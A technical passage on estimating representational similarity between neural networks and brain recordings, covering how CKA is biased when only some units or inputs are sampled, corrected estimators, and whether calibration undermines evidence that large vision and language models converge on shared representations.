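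Suppose that, in a layer whose participation ratio is otherwise 50, five of the 500 inputs have activations that lie in one shared direction and are five times the typical length. Those five then account for about three quarters of the layer's HSIC with itself. If the second layer has similar outliers, the CKA between the two layers mostly reflects whether the same five inputs are unusual in both. Another random sample of 500 could easily contain three such inputs or eight, which would shift the score. The sampling error is therefore more like that of a comparison with five inputs than one with 500, and the √2/n scatter for Gaussian data no longer applies. Recomputing the score without the one percent of inputs that have the longest activations is a quick check. Davari and colleagues recommend reporting several similarity measures together, which would help here if at least one of them limits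 the influence of any single input.

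## CKA when only some units are recorded

Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of inputs but not for a limited number of units. A brain recording may pick up a hundred neurons from a region that holds millions. If those hundred are meant to represent the whole region, the score comes out too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it can fall close to zero even when the two full populations are perfectly aligned, and that the shortfall grows with the dimension of the representation. (Their rule for the participation ratio, used earlier, comes from a different paper.)

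This error multiplies the true CKA, so it leaves a true CKA of zero unchanged and could not have shown up in the random matrices of the previous section. Murphy and colleagues took the steady zeros for those matrices as a sign that debiased CKA does not depend on the number of units. Chun and colleagues reply that the zeros come from the correction for inputs, and that the score still depends on the number of units whenever the true CKA is above zero.

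### A unit compared with itself

Linear HSIC is a sum of squared covariances over pairs of units. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives an average, which should stay the same when only a random sample of units is recorded. This holds for the numerator of CKA, where each pair takes one unit from each system.

The denominator compares each system with itself. With m recorded units there are m² pairs, and m of them match a unit with itself. If every unit has variance 1, the squared covariance of a self-pair is 1, while pairs of distinct units in a large population average only 1/PR. Self-pairs make up 1/m of the pairs in the recording, compared with a negligible share in a population of millions.

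Suppose two systems have identical geometry with a participation ratio of 4, and a researcher records two units from each. The pairs in the numerator average 0.25. Within one system, the two self-pairs contribute 1 each and the two distinct pairs average 0.25, for an overall average of 0.625. The score is about 0.25/0.625, or 0.4, although the true CKA is 1. The same count for any number of units gives the formula of Chun and colleagues:

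$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1-1}{m_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PR}_2-1}{m_2}\right)}}$$

The next table gives the debiased score for two perfectly aligned systems with the same participation ratio.

| Participation ratio | 20 units recorded | 100 units | 500 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
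| 500 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Adding more inputs doesn't reduce the loss, because the number of inputs does not appear in the formula. Unequal variances increase the loss, because a few high-variance units dominate the self-pairs. If the average squared variance is twice the square of the average variance, this has the same effect as doubling the participation ratio.

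When one side is an artificial network with every unit recorded, only the brain's factor remains. With a participation ratio of 50 and 100 neurons, perfect alignment would score 0.82. The fMRI regions in the previous section ranged from 112 to 997 voxels. If voxels behaved like randomly sampled units and each region had a participation ratio of 50, the smallest region would score 83 percent of its true value and the largest 98 percent. These figures are only a rough guide because a voxel averages over many neurons, but they suggest that debiasing doesn't fully remove the effect of region size.

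### Leaving out the self-pairs

The correction treats units the way the unbiased HSIC estimator treats inputs. Let x_α be the column of activations of unit α, and let HSIC₁ be the unbiased estimator from the previous section. The corrected HSIC of a system with itself averages over pairs of distinct units only:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_C(X)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}\mathrm{HSIC}_1\!\left(x_\alpha x_\alpha^{\top},\,x_\beta x_\beta^{\top}\right)$$

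In the example with two units per system, this discards the self-pairs and leaves an average of 0.25, so the ratio returns to 1. Computing every pair separately would be slow for a wide layer. Xiong and colleagues instead compute HSIC₁ once for the whole layer and subtract the m self-pair terms, each of which needs only the sums of the first four powers of one unit's activations.

Corrected CKA uses this quantity for both terms in the denominator and the ordinary HSIC₁ in the numerator. It is still somewhat biased because it divides one estimate by another. To average 1 for perfectly aligned systems, it must sometimes exceed 1. With several independent recordings, averaging the HSICs before dividing reduces the remaining bias in proportion to the number of recordings. The same averaging would not remove the bias in debiased CKA, because its denominator is too large on average.

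Chun and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated linear units with random weights, where both systems had the same weight distribution and the true CKA was 1. With 200 units per system and 300 dimensions, the formula gives a debiased CKA of 0.40. The simulated scores followed the formula, and the corrected estimator stayed near 1 even with few units.

Leaving out self-pairs also removes some measurement noise. Noise that is independent across neurons inflates each neuron's variance but not its covariance with other neurons, so it affects only the self-pairs. Shared noise, such as that from a change in the animal's arousal, affects pairs of distinct neurons too. Xiong and colleagues show that the bias from shared noise in their HSIC-based distance shrinks with more repeats of each input, but not with more inputs or more neurons. Two repeats are enough to remove it if the calculation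 takes one neuron's response in each pair from the first presentation and the other's from the second.

### Recordings from visual cortex

The neural data come from two macaques that viewed about 20,000 photographs while electrodes recorded from visual areas V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which responds to objects. One animal had 1,046 electrodes and the other 960.

Chun and colleagues first split the electrodes from one area in one animal into two random groups, whose true CKA should be 1 on average. Plug-in and debiased CKA were both well below 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the corrected score stayed close to 1. With 2,000 images, the plug-in and debiased scores were nearly the same, so having too few images can't explain the low scores.

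The corrected CKA score between the two animals was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. The correction assumes that the electrodes sample each area at random, but the arrays cover only a few patches of cortex. Some of the difference between the animals may therefore come from where the surgeons placed the arrays.

With all three estimators, V1 matched the early layers of ResNet18 and CORnet-S, IT matched the late ones, and scores were lower for IT. But the corrected scores between the two animals were also lower in IT, by a similar factor, so relative to that ceiling the networks were about equally close to V1, V4 and IT. The uncorrected scores could not have supported this conclusion, because those for V4 and IT were still changing when Chun and colleagues used every electrode they had.

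In another analysis, correcting CKA reversed a finding about V1. The analysis compared the responses of one set of neurons to two categories of object, so the matched rows were neurons and the sampled columns were images. A low CKA means that the area represents the categories differently. Debiased CKA was low in V1, which suggested that this early area already separates objects by category. But corrected CKA was near 1 for every pair of categories, and the debiased score was low only because each category had few images.

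### Eigenvectors lost to sampling

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, explain the same loss with random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large matrices with random entries. Each eigenvector of a Gram matrix is a pattern across the inputs, and its eigenvalue is the strength of that pattern. With λᵢ and uᵢ for one system and μₐ and wₐ for the other, CKA is a weighted sum of squared overlaps:

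$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{a}\lambda_i\,\mu_a\,\langle u_i,w_a\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\;\sum_a\mu_a^2}}$$

Recording few neurons rotates the measured eigenvectors away from those of the full population. In the simplest case, one eigenvalue is larger than the rest, which are all equal. If the largest eigenvalue exceeds a threshold set by the ratio of inputs to neurons, its measured eigenvector keeps a substantial overlap with the true one. Below the threshold, the measured eigenvector delocalises, meaning it spreads across the eigenvectors of the equal eigenvalues, and its overlap with the true one drops to the order of 1/n.

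Neural data usually have eigenvalues that fall off gradually, roughly as a power law k^(−s), where k is the rank. A short perturbation argument shows how many eigenvectors survive. The gap between eigenvalue k and the next is about s/k of its size, while sampling m neurons disturbs it by about 1/√m of its size. Neighbouring eigenvectors mix once the disturbance exceeds the gap, so the number that can still be resolved grows as the square root of m. Adding up the leakage into all neighbours gives

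$$1-\langle u_k,\tilde u_k\rangle^2\approx\frac{\pi^2k^2}{3s^2m}$$

where ũₖ is the true eigenvector. For s = 1.2, half of the overlap is gone by about the second eigenvector with 20 neurons, the fifth with 100 and the tenth with 500. The constant is rough because the approximation fails when the loss is large, but the square root means that doubling the number of usable eigenvectors takes four times as many neurons. The number of inputs drops out, and Kang and colleagues likewise find that extra inputs hardly affect the leading eigenvectors.

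Their remedy fits a power law to the measured eigenvalues, calculates how much each eigenvector should have spread, and searches for the true overlaps, each between 0 and 1, that would produce the measured ones. Only the leading overlaps are recoverable, but CKA gives those the most weight. In simulations with a true score of 1, the method gave scores close to 1 with as few as about 20 neurons.

Kang and colleagues also show that sampling can reverse a ranking. They simulated a brain and two models, one sharing the brain's first three eigenvectors and the other sharing the next three more strongly. They measured similarity by averaging squared canonical correlations over the top ten components, which ignores the eigenvalues. The second model was truly closer to the brain, but the first scored higher with 200 inputs and 30 neurons. Debiased CKA is safer for ranking models against the same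 recording, because its numerator is correct on average and the inflated brain term shrinks every model's score by the same factor. That factor can differ between brain areas or recordings, so rankings across them can still be wrong.

Two comparisons with macaque recordings test the method on real data. One compared 20 of 103 neurons from the visual area V2 with 32 image models. The inferred similarities were consistently higher than the raw ones, but any correction for this bias would raise them, so the increase alone doesn't show that the correction is the right size. The conference abstract *Spectral analysis of representational similarity with limited neurons* compares 168 IT neurons, recorded over 3,200 images, with the last convolutional layer of WideResNet50, an image classifier. The theory predicted the measured CKA well. The inferred score varied more from sample to sample than the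 measured CKA but was fairly stable across numbers of neurons and images. With many images, though, it still rose as neurons were added, so some bias probably remained.

The same abstract reports that, with the number of neurons fixed, measured CKA fell as inputs were added. This happens because a few inputs cannot show the full dimensionality of a high-dimensional representation. Suppose the true participation ratio is 100 and a researcher compares 100 neurons with a fully recorded, perfectly aligned network. With 50 inputs, the measured participation ratio is 33 and the plug-in score is about 0.87. With 500 inputs, the measured ratio rises to 83 and the score drops to 0.74. At 50 inputs, the upward bias from having few inputs offset more of the downward bias from recording few neurons.

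### A distance with an unbiased estimator

Sampling inputs already rules out an unbiased estimator of CKA, as the previous section explained, and Xiong and colleagues prove that sampling units does too. Let every unit of one system respond to an input u between 0 and 1 as cos(2πu). In the other system, a fraction p of the units respond in the same way and the rest respond as cos(4πu). The true CKA is

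$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$$

A researcher who records m units of the second system can learn about p only from the number of units of each kind. The average of any estimate based on those counts is a polynomial in p. This formula is not a polynomial in p, so no estimate of it can be unbiased for every value of p.

The same example rules out an unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance, which is the average squared gap between two sets of points after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. Here it equals 2 − 2√p, which is not a polynomial either. Neither result shows how large the bias must be, and the corrected estimator for CKA has little bias.

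The squared centred kernel distance (CKD²) from the previous section has no division, so it avoids the problem here too. Using HSIC_C for each system's HSIC with itself and HSIC₁ for the HSIC between the two makes the estimate unbiased when both inputs and units are random samples. Xiong and colleagues then bound its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}\le C\left[\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right],\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1n+\frac1{m_1}+\frac1{m_2}$$

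The constant C depends on the largest fourth moment of the units' responses, which reflects how extreme those responses can be. The bound tightens as the two systems become more alike, because its first term is zero when the distance between them is zero.

The bound is a weak guarantee for a particular experiment. For responses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the proof allows a constant of 65,536 multiplying ε². With 500 inputs and 4,096 sampled units per system, the bound on the standard deviation is 0.64, although CKD² cannot exceed 0.125 for such responses. Xiong and colleagues expect the best constant to be far smaller. They recommend estimating the variance by resampling inputs and units together, except when the distance is near zero, where they suggest a permutation test.

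The rate is more useful for planning. With 2,000 images and 50 neurons per animal, doubling the images reduces ε by less than 1 percent, while doubling the neurons nearly halves it. They therefore advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal, unless one costs much more than the other. The variance followed the predicted pattern in random networks, trained image networks and the macaque recordings described above. The variance of CKA changed much less regularly with the two sample sizes.

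### Dimension and the number of inputs

The dimension of the input space does not appear in this rate, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that similarity estimation avoids the curse of dimensionality, in which the data needed grow exponentially with dimension. Estimating a single neuron's response to every possible image is an example of a problem with this curse.

The CKD bound seems to disagree with an earlier result because the two treat neurons differently. In the CKD bound, neurons are samples from a population, so more of them help. *Estimating shape distances on neural representations with limited samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) studies the plug-in Procrustes distance and finds that doubling the number of neurons requires four times as many inputs. In that bound, neurons are the axes of the space, so each extra one adds covariances to estimate.

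The fourfold figure is also an upper limit. Their guaranteed error for d neurons and n inputs grows roughly as d/√n. They prove that the dependence on n cannot improve, but leave open whether √d could replace d, in which case doubling the neurons would require only twice the inputs. Twice the inputs is enough in the simple case of unrelated systems with d uncorrelated units of variance 1 and many more inputs than units. The Procrustes distance depends on the sum of the singular values of the cross-covariance matrix, and noise makes all of them positive, which creates a false overlap of about 0.85√(d/n) per unit. The false overlap is 0.085 for 100 units and 10,000 inputs, and 200 units need 20,000 inputs to match it. HSIC sums the squared singular values instead, so the noise contribution can be subtracted exactly.

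Both bounds concern absolute error, so the difference between absolute and relative error does not explain this disagreement. It does limit what the CKD result shows, because a small absolute error can still be large relative to the quantity being estimated. In the linear simulation of Chun and colleagues, a system's HSIC with itself is 1/D for D input dimensions. When D is large, the standard deviation of the corrected estimate is about 2/(nm) regardless of D, or 0.00004 for 500 inputs and 100 units. That is 40 percent of the true HSIC at D = 10,000 and four times the true HSIC at D = 100,000.

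So the amount of data needed doesn't grow exponentially with D, but in this example the number of inputs times the number of units must still grow in proportion to D to keep the relative error fixed. The simulations of Xiong and colleagues don't settle this, because they divide the variance by CKD², whereas the squared relative error is the variance divided by (CKD²)². Xiong and colleagues do observe that the distance between their random networks shrinks as the input dimension rises.

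Pospisil and colleagues used mouse recordings over 2,800 images to build populations of 40 neurons with a known similarity of either 0 or 1. The plug-in estimate failed to detect the low similarity. An estimator that lets the user trade bias against variance did better, but its confidence intervals for shape similarity in the mouse data were still very wide.

### Networks with every unit on record

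If a researcher reads all 4,096 units of two layers and wants the CKA between those layers, the estimate has no unit-sampling bias, so debiased CKA is enough.

The bias returns when the researcher keeps only some coordinates to save storage. Suppose the units have equal variance and the two layers are perfectly aligned. Keeping a random 256 of 4,096 units in each layer would reduce the score to about 0.85 at a participation ratio of 50 and 0.35 at 500. Random projection to 256 dimensions has a similar effect. Neither step is necessary for linear CKA, because a Gram matrix is a sum over units and a program can compute it one block of units at a time.

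If only the subset of units is available, the correction for brain recordings slightly overcorrects. It drops self-pairs (each unit paired with itself) because it assumes an unlimited population, but in a layer of 4,096 units they are part of the true HSIC. At a participation ratio of 500, perfect alignment would give a CKA of about 1.14 instead of 1. Giving self-pairs a weight of 1/4,096 instead of dropping them fixes this. When the same 256 coordinates are compared before and after fine-tuning, the numerator needs the correction too, because it also pairs each unit with its own later version.

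The bias also matters when researchers treat a layer's units as a sample from an idealised, much wider layer. Two tables of independent noise, each with 500 rows and 4,096 columns, have a plug-in CKA of 0.89. If the columns are all the units in each layer, the true value is 0 and the score is far too high. Xiong and colleagues treat the same kind of data as a sample from unlimited populations of units in which each input resembles only itself. Both populations then have the same geometry, so the true value on those inputs is 1 and the score is too low. Debiased CKA gives about 0, which is correct for the first target but too low by about 1 for the second. Researchers can't tell from the data which target is the right one, so they have to say which one the score is meant to estimate.

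For trained layers with a participation ratio near 50, the choice makes little difference at a width of 4,096, where the loss is about 1 percent, but it matters more at small widths. Two 256-unit layers drawn from the same idealised wide layer would have a debiased CKA of about 0.84, compared with 0.99 for two 4,096-unit layers. A study of network width could therefore correctly report that its wider networks agree more with one another, even if the networks differed only in how many units they had drawn from the same source.

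## Whether large models converge on one representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that models' representations become more similar as the models grow. It proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions correspond to the shadows, and a large enough model of either should recover the same structure behind them.

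Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations can serve many tasks at once and because larger models are more likely to find the best one. They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every photograph and caption preserves all the information about the event it records. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph contains, so the support for convergence comes mainly from measurements.

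To compare vision and language models, the researchers took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models. They took each image's activations from the class token, a position that vision transformers use to summarise the whole image, and averaged each caption's activations over its tokens. They then clipped the most extreme activation values and scaled each input's activation vector to length 1. Since nobody knows in advance which layers should match, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best score.

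Language models that predicted text better agreed more closely with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the agreement scores only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They first tried CKA, which showed a very weak trend even between models of the same kind, so they switched to a measure based on nearest neighbours. They argue that CKA also depends on how far apart unrelated items are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but a trend is weaker evidence when researchers choose the measure after seeing which one shows it.

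### Nearest-neighbour overlap

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap starts from the k inputs closest to input i in each model. With N_X(i) and N_Y(i) for these two sets, it is

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues used k = 10, so a score of 0.16 means that, on average, 1.6 of an image's ten nearest images have captions that are also among the ten nearest to that image's caption.

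Gröger and colleagues prove that the null baseline of this measure is k/(n − 1). Input i has n − 1 possible neighbours, so if the two models are unrelated, each of its k neighbours in the first model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the second. The expected number of shared neighbours is therefore k²/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives the baseline.

The baseline doesn't depend on layer width because each neighbor set holds exactly k inputs. For k = 10, it is 0.0098 with 1,024 inputs and 0.020 with 500. By comparison, the baseline of plug-in CKA in the running example was 0.89. The best score that Huh and colleagues report is about sixteen times the chance level, so width can't explain it.

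### Width and the search for the best layer

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on 204 pairs, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. The ratio of width to number of inputs, d/n, ran from 0.19 (192 units) to 8 (8,192 units). More capable language models tend to be wider, so the null baseline of plug-in CKA rises with capability. With equal variances, the formula from the section on random matrices gives an unrelated pair a CKA of 0.50 when both layers have 1,024 units, and 0.67 when the language layer is widened to 8,192. Real layers have steeper spectra and lower baselines, but their baselines also depend on width. In pairs of vision models from the same family, on the same 1,024 images, the chance score from shuffled data rose with the pair's total width, with a correlation of 0.88.

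Reporting the best layer pair also inflates the result. Let M be the number of layer pairs, and suppose that without any relationship each pair's score has mean μ and a tail no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that a given score exceeds μ + t is then at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The chance that at least one of the M scores does so is at most the sum of the separate chances:

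$$P(\max-\mu\ge t)\;\le\;M\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$$

For small t the right-hand side is above 1 and tells us nothing. It falls to 1 at t = σ√(2 log M) and drops steeply beyond that, so the maximum rarely lies much higher. Adding up the remaining tail gives

$$\mathbb E[\max]\;\le\;\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\log M}}$$

The inflation grows at most as √(log M). The proof doesn't assume that layers are independent, and correlations between neighbouring layers make the actual inflation smaller. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 layer pairs, and the best of 4 independent normal scores averages 1.0σ above the mean. With 128 layers each there are 16,384 pairs, and the best averages about 4.0σ above the mean. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models over this range of depths, and the best plug-in CKA rose with the number of layers.

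σ is small for the measures used here. On 1,024 inputs it is at most about 0.0014 for linear CKA, so searching 768 layer pairs (32 layers by 24) would add less than 0.005 to the score. The baseline μ also differs between layers, which is a more serious problem. A search for the maximum tends to select the layers with the highest participation ratios, because these have the highest chance scores, and a deeper model has more layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues also describe the layer search as compounding the effect of width.

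### Calibrating the reported maximum

Their remedy is a permutation null for the number that the researcher finally reports, including the search over layers:

1. Compute the similarity of every layer pair and take the maximum.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in the second model, using the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Recompute every layer pair and take the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times with new shuffles.
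5. Sort all the maxima, including the real one, and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold τ.
6. Rescale the real maximum so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose two models have two layers each and a researcher makes 19 shuffles. The table gives the scores for the real pairing and the first three shuffles.

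| Pairing | Layers 1, 1 | Layers 1, 2 | Layers 2, 1 | Layers 2, 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

If the other 16 maxima are all below 0.40, the 19th of the 20 sorted values is 0.40. The calibrated score is (0.52 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.20, and the p-value is 1/20. If a wider pair of models has a real maximum of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.625, its calibrated score is 0.075/0.375, which is also 0.20. The wider pair looks much more alike when judged by raw scores, but not after calibration.

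All layers need the same shuffle because neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so their chance scores are correlated. Shuffling each layer separately would break this correlation, which would raise the maximum score expected by chance and set the threshold too high. Gröger and colleagues show that calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum makes the opposite error, leaving part of the inflation in place. The full procedure takes little compute for most measures, because a shuffle only reorders the rows and columns of a Gram matrix. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

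### Which trends survive

Gröger and colleagues summarised each trend as the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Measure | Model pairs | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
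| RV coefficient | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods and not on global geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It narrows the original claim without refuting it, because two models with the same global geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse doesn't hold. Huh and colleagues' main evidence was neighbour overlap, which calibration hardly changes.

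After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than shuffled data, by both CKA and neighbour overlap. Vision and language models share some global structure, but calibration removes most of the evidence that they share more of it as they become more capable.

Even that conclusion is less certain than it looks from the table. The 204 pairs involve only 12 language models. If each language model counts as one observation, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.81, which is consistent with either no trend or a strong one. The correlation also depends on which models are included. The RV coefficient is an older name for linear CKA, so the difference between 0.31 and 0.45 must come from the smaller set of vision models.

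Debiased CKA is the hardest result to explain. Its null baseline is zero at any width, so width inflation can't account for its correlation of 0.65 with capability before calibration. By the estimate above, the layer search adds only a few thousandths to the score. Correcting for that could remove the trend only if the models' scores differed by about the same small amount. Some growth in global similarity may therefore be real.

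### Limits of a shifted zero point

The objection that Xiong and colleagues raise to resampled zero points, mentioned in the first section, has less force here. Gröger and colleagues read every unit of each layer, and rescaling removes part of the bias from limited inputs. If two layers have equal participation ratios, dividing by 1 − τ undoes the compression of plug-in CKA, and the calibrated score comes out close to the population value c. If the ratios differ, the same arithmetic gives

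$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{cal}}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{(1+r_1)(1+r_2)}-\sqrt{r_1r_2}},\qquad r_i=\frac{\mathrm{PR}_i}{n}$$

The denominator is then above 1, so the score is too low. Suppose an image layer has a participation ratio of 50, the true CKA is 0.30 and there are 1,024 inputs. A language layer with the same ratio would get a calibrated score of 0.30, but one with a ratio of 1,000 would get 0.25. If larger language models have higher-dimensional layers, calibration could flatten a real upward trend.

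Shuffling also requires exchangeable samples, which means that if the models were unrelated, reassigning the captions to different images would not change the data's distribution. Images from the same few Wikipedia articles would break this condition, like the tokens from one passage in the first section.

A calibrated score of zero is not evidence that two representations have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues say they report the presence or absence of evidence for convergence. For example, when they used CKA with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.1, which counts only very close inputs as similar, most model pairs did not score significantly above shuffled data. They took this as a sign that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close the neighbours are.

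But at that bandwidth the kernel value is nearly 0 even for nearest neighbours. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between an input and its nearest neighbour in the same set of 1,024. It was 0.80 for the vision model DINOv2 and 0.50 for the language model OpenLLaMA. For rows of length 1, a cosine of 0.80 gives a kernel value of exp(−20), or about two billionths. Each Gram matrix is then almost an identity matrix, so the plug-in CKA between two of them is near 1 and stays there when the inputs are shuffled. At a bandwidth of 0.5, a cosine of 0.80 gives a kernel value of 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues did find alignment with that setting.

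### Structure and distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tests agreement on distances more directly. The paper points out that neighbour overlap is local and doesn't use exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. When the two measures give different results, the comparison therefore can't show whether the cause is the scale (local or global) or the use of distances.

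To separate the two, they added a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. A program builds the tree by going through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and linking each pair that belongs to two still-separate groups. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

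You et al. used the same 204 model pairs and the same calibration, with 500 shuffles. Tree overlap was significant for every pair and generally rose with model capability. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. They conclude that models also converge on global structure.

That conclusion depends on how global a spanning tree is. The tree always includes the link between an input and its nearest neighbour, because that is the first link considered that touches the input. One link can be the nearest-neighbour link of at most two inputs, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. More than half of the supposedly global measure is therefore local information, which probably explains part of the high correlation.

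They then required the distances to match too. After rescaling each model's distances to a common range, they gave every shared link or neighbour a weight:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the calibration threshold. With τ = 0.1, a mismatch of 10 percent reduces the weight to 0.39.

| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
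|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter tolerance must lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge, so the table alone is weak evidence about convergence. The three figures for neighbour overlap are roughly consistent with mismatches that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of about 16 percent. A mean that small does not necessarily show good agreement, because distances in high-dimensional layers often vary little. The upward trend with model size also flattened as the tolerance tightened, which is more informative than the lower scores. Tests within model families confirmed the flattening for language and vision models, and the pattern also appeared with video and text.

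The study's results support Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that models converge much more on which inputs belong together than on exact distances. The study also presents evidence against their claim that the convergence is only local, but the make-up of the spanning tree weakens that evidence.

### Neighbours in a larger collection

Koepke and colleagues question whether neighbour overlap on 1,024 inputs is local at all. Ten neighbours are about 1 percent of such a set, and the nearest available image may have little in common with the one in question. Two models can agree on these neighbours simply because neither has a better candidate. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA collapsed:

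| Collection searched | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so the measure doesn't inevitably collapse in a large collection. The overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable as the collection grew when k was set to 1 percent of its size.

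This drop occurs because the score tests finer distinctions as inputs are added with k fixed, not because of sampling bias. Neighbour overlap at a fixed k therefore has no single population value to recover. With ten neighbours, it measures whether two models agree on broad categories among 1,024 items, but on details among 15 million. An overlap of 0.008 in the larger collection is still thousands of times the chance level, so it would easily pass a permutation test even though the models disagree on more than 99 percent of the neighbours.

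The trend with capability also depends on this choice. In a collection of one million items, better language models had higher overlap with DINOv2 when k was 10,000 (1 percent of the collection), but not when k was 10. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line from the original models predicted newer language models' overlap worse than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

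Koepke and colleagues suggest that the "local" similarity that survived calibration and the "global" similarity whose trend vanished both reflect the same coarse agreement. This doesn't by itself explain why only the local trend survived. One possible reason is that CKA depends mostly on a few broad distinctions that even weaker models already share. On photographs with detailed captions, three principal components carried 80 percent of the weight in CKA. Caption quality also matters, since replacing the short Wikipedia captions with generated descriptions raised the similarity. As those descriptions grew longer, calibrated CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82 and then levelled off. With the original captions, some agreement was missing because the language models never received the necessary information.

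### Agreement that comes from shared inputs

More data can't determine what a high similarity score is evidence of. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about. A network state that occurs for horses and for cows at dusk could represent "horse" or "horse or cow". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A more practical version of the problem is that the activations of two networks given the same inputs can vary together even if neither network has learned anything.

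In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding separate, heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet image classifier. On the same 20 photographs, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and its fine-tuned copy had a CKA of only 0.95. By this measure, the random networks appeared more alike than the related ones.

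With only twenty photographs, two unrelated layers with a participation ratio of 10 would have a plug-in CKA of about 0.33. But more photographs wouldn't remove the effect. Suppose each unit in a wide, untrained layer computes a random weighted sum of the pixels. Summed over many units, the similarity of two images in this layer is proportional to their similarity as raw pixels, so all such layers have nearly the same Gram matrix. If the images have a participation ratio of 50, two untrained layers of 4,096 units have a CKA of about 0.99 even with unlimited images. Debiasing doesn't change this score, because 0.99 is the correct population value.

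Cui and colleagues remove the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs explain. With K₀ for the Gram matrix of the raw inputs and K for that of a layer, they fit K as a multiple of K₀ by least squares and keep the remainder:

$$K_{\text{adjusted}}=K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}(K_0)_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K_0)_{ij}^2}$$

The remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which a valid Gram matrix can't, so they set these to zero before computing CKA. The score of the random networks fell from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected.

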